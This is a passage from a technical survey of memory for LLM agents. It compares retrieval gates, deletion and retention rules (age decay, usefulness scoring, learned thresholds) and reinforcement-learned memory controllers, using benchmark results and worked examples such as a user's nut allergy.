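A program can also check each retrieved record before it enters the prompt. MemGate, the system in *Beyond Similarity*, is a small neural network that compares each retrieved record with the request and weakens the record's features that don't suit the request. In OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer, MemGate reduced leakage between unrelated parts of a user's life from 27.0% to 3.5% with GPT-4o-mini. The F1 score on LoCoMo rose from 38.9 to 40.8.

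This is a much better trade-off than the similarity threshold in the PersistBench tests, which stopped leakage by blocking nearly every record. However, LoCoMo's questions are directly about stored facts, so they don't show whether MemGate would let through an allergy record when the request mentions only macarons.

An agent can also use fixed rules to choose which records to retrieve. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) describes a coding agent whose program rejects any record that is out of date, replaced by a newer one or from the wrong project, then ranks the rest. Its developers planned to compare these rules with plain similarity search but did not do so. None of the versions they tested retrieved a harmful record, so the results don't show whether the rules help.

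*D-Mem* (You, Yuan and Cai, 2026) uses a check to decide when retrieved facts are not enough. It first retrieves 30 extracted facts and drafts an answer. A language model then checks whether the draft is relevant, consistent with the facts and complete. If the draft fails any of these tests, D-Mem reads the entire conversation in chunks of 60 messages, extracts the facts that bear on the question and answers again.

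The second reading can recover details that fact extraction lost. In one conversation, a speaker wrote on 8 May that she had been to a support group "yesterday". The stored fact kept the date of the message but not the word "yesterday", so the first answer was 8 May. The second, full reading gave the correct date, 7 May.

The table shows accuracy and average tokens per question with GPT-4o-mini.

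| Method | LoCoMo | Tokens | REALTALK | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved facts only | 72.7% | 2,191 | 59.1% | 2,303 |
| Full reading when the draft fails | 76.3% | 12,681 | 62.5% | 16,786 |
| Full reading every time | 78.4% | 35,435 | 62.8% | 48,772 |

The check sent about a quarter of the questions to the full reading. On LoCoMo, it gained 3.6 points, whereas choosing the same number of questions at random would have gained about 1.4, so the check identified questions that needed more work. This approach still used nearly six times as many tokens as retrieval alone.

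You et al. report that D-Mem recovers 96.7% of the full reading's F1 score on LoCoMo. Retrieval alone recovers 92.6%, so the check adds only 4.1 percentage points, a little over half of the possible improvement.

### Deletion under a size limit

Deletion caused most of the errors in Huang's test of a five-fact store, so a developer needs a good reason to delete anything. One possible reason is that useless records make search worse.

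Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested ways to choose which records an agent keeps, using GPT-5-mini on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The agent stored a record of each attempt and retrieved five for each new task. Most versions could keep only 50 records. Reddy's TraceRetain scores records by features such as success, age, frequency of use, similarity to other records and past usefulness, then deletes the lowest-scoring ones. One version uses fixed weights for these features, and another tunes the weights on 20 practice tasks.

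In a second test, after each real record, the program added three fake ones describing failed attempts at the same task, so 75% of the store was noise. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 100 and the precision, which is the share of retrieved records that described a success on a closely related task.

| Rule | Solved, clean | Precision, clean | Solved, 75% noise | Precision, 75% noise |
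|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 88 | – | 88 | – |
| Keep everything | 99 | 20.2% | 95 | 12.4% |
| Delete the oldest | 97 | 15.8% | 94 | 3.8% |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 99 | 16.1% | 96 | 15.4% |
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 97 | 16.9% | 97 | 16.6% |

On clean tasks, memory clearly helped, but the choice of deletion rule made no measurable difference. The agent solved 96 tasks with random deletion, 96 with deletion of the least recently used records, and 94 with deletion of the least frequently used.

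The rules differed in precision when fake records were added as noise. Deleting the oldest records did worst because each task added four new records, so a 50-record memory covered only the last 12 or 13 tasks. Keeping everything preserved the good records, but the fakes had the same task descriptions and matched new requests just as well. TraceRetain removed many of the fakes because it could detect that they described failures.

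The best and worst memory rules still differed by only three tasks solved, which is within the margin of error. Precision was also a poor guide to success on 50 new tasks, where keeping everything had by far the highest precision (45.2%) but solved 47 tasks, while the other memory rules solved 48 or 49. Reddy acknowledges that the noise suited TraceRetain's features. A rule that deleted failures first might have done as well, but the study did not include one.

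### Age, use, redundancy and past usefulness

Each basis for deletion can remove something the user still needs:

| Basis | Deletes first | Possible mistake in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The oldest records | The January record about meat and dairy, which the dinner request in May needs |
| Use | Records that the program seldom retrieves or hasn't retrieved recently | Ana's walnut allergy, if she visits once a year |
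| Redundancy | Records that nearly repeat others | A second report of the same date error, which shows that the first repair didn't last |
| Past usefulness | Records that have not improved results | A new record that has had no chance to help |

Deletion by age often follows a decay curve. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, use the form

retention = e^(−λt)

where t is the time since the last use and λ sets the speed of decay. If retention halves every 30 days, the diet record from 12 January is down to about 5% by 25 May, while the coding record from 6 May is still at 64%. The program would delete the diet record first, although the user's diet is likely to matter for longer than a repair to one script. A single decay rate is therefore a poor choice for a store that mixes lasting facts with passing events.

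Exact duplicates are the safest records to delete, since the remaining copy holds the same information. A record's past usefulness is closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is hard to measure when the prompt contains several records. BEAM, the system in *Memory as Belief*, reruns each completed task, leaving out a different record each time. If the agent succeeds with all the records but fails without one of them, BEAM credits that record. A task with five records needs five extra runs.

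BEAM also accounts for how much evidence there is about each record. A record that helped in its only trial is less certain to be useful than one that helped in 97 out of 100. BEAM represents a record's usefulness as a probability distribution, which is wide when there is little evidence. It ranks records by random draws from these distributions, so less tested records are sometimes chosen. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BEAM averaged 53.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 48.2% without memory and 48.7% with MemRL. These results come from using the method to choose records for the prompt, so they don't show how well it would work for deletion.

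When a user asks the program to delete a record, it should do so immediately, however useful the record has been. If the aim is only to improve search, the developer can instead move old records to an archive that the ordinary search ignores, and restore them if the rule that selected them turns out to be wrong.

### Learning what to keep and when to retrieve

When the store has a size limit, the program has to choose what to keep before it knows the next question, a problem that Li, Banerjee and Che (2026), in *EMBER*, call budgeted evidence survival. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback*, derive a threshold for each new fact. Let η be the probability that a later answer will use the fact. Storing a fact that proves useful gains b, storing a useless one costs s, and discarding a useful one costs m. The program should store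 the fact if

η ≥ s / (b + s + m)

For example, suppose b and s are both 1. If discarding the fact would do no harm beyond the lost gain, m is 0, and the program should store the fact only when η, the chance of use, is at least 50%. For an allergy, m might be 8, and the program should store it when η is at least 10%.

Learning η is difficult because the feedback is one-sided: the program can find out whether a fact is useful only if it has stored it. It therefore has to store some facts that it expects to be useless, or it could keep discarding useful ones indefinitely. The feedback is also slow, since a fact that nobody has needed for months may still matter later.

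Ji and colleagues first learn which facts are useful from other users' histories, then adapt to the current user. In synthetic histories of 20 users, a simple classifier ranked a useful fact above a useless one 76% of the time when it had learned from the same user and 62% when it had learned only from others, compared with 50% for guessing. With longer histories, the figures were 72% and 67%. They report that their complete method retained more of the needed facts than storing everything and deleting the oldest facts when the store was full.

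The method can miss useful facts because it counts a fact as useful only if a search finds it and a model confirms that it helps. If searches about macarons never find the record of a nut allergy, the program will learn to treat that record as useless and may stop storing others like it.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, apply reinforcement learning to the other decisions. Reinforcement learning tries different actions and adjusts later choices according to a reward. Their controller, MemCon, can retrieve a few records or many, repeat a search with different wording, insert a plan that worked before, merge or delete records, or do nothing. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

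Q(s, a) + w√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here, s describes the situation, including the type of task, the size of the store and whether the agent is stuck. Q is the reward estimated from past results, N(s) is the number of decisions made in that situation, and N(s, a) is how often the controller chose action a there. The second term favours actions the controller has rarely tried, and w sets how strongly.

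GPT-4.1-mini solved 59.7% of ALFWorld tasks with fixed retrieval settings and 64.9% with the learned controller using the same store, a difference of seven tasks out of 134. Adding reusable plans and instructions for splitting up tasks raised the success rate to 67.9%. Across six benchmarks, the complete system scored 2.6 to 4.2 points higher than fixed retrieval and used 11% to 24% fewer input tokens, depending on the program that ran the agent.

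MemCon's results are stronger evidence for learning when to retrieve than for learning what to forget. The controller credits each choice only with the result of the current task, so it can't learn that deleting a record helped with later tasks. It also has to try every action at least once in each kind of situation, including actions that are probably bad. This is acceptable in a simulated household but less so with a real user. *MEMOIR* (2026) proposes using outcomes to revise decisions about what to keep and retrieve, without training a model.

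### When the gate makes mistakes

Any check on memory can also introduce errors. D-Mem's published scores imply that its check missed about three in five wrong drafts on both LoCoMo and REALTALK. On LoCoMo, more than half of the drafts it rejected were already correct. The full reading then used tens of thousands of tokens on a question the draft had already answered correctly, and sometimes replaced that answer with a wrong one.

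A filter can also remove evidence. You and colleagues had a language model discard irrelevant facts before answering. On REALTALK, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 59.1% to 60.7% but lowered Qwen3-235B's from 62.5% to 60.0%. They suspect Qwen3-235B discarded facts whose connection to the question was only implied.

Training can reduce such errors. Wu and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, as the memory agent. Before training, it lowered the number of command-line tasks solved from 56 to 54. After training on examples and then with reinforcement learning, it raised the number to 58. The differences are small, but the average reward followed the same pattern.

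How accurate a gate must be depends on how much the retrieved records help or harm the agent. Suppose that in every 100 requests, the agent retrieves a useful record 20 times, gaining 40 points each time, and a misleading one 80 times, losing 5 points each time. Without a gate, it gains 800 points and loses 400. A gate that blocks 90% of the misleading records prevents the loss of 360 points, so it raises the total score only if it blocks less than 45% of the useful ones. If a stronger base model loses just 1 point to each misleading record, the same gate prevents the loss of only 72 points and must block less than 9% of the useful ones. A gate that helps one model can therefore hurt its successor, so a developer who upgrades the base model should test the agent again with the gate switched off.
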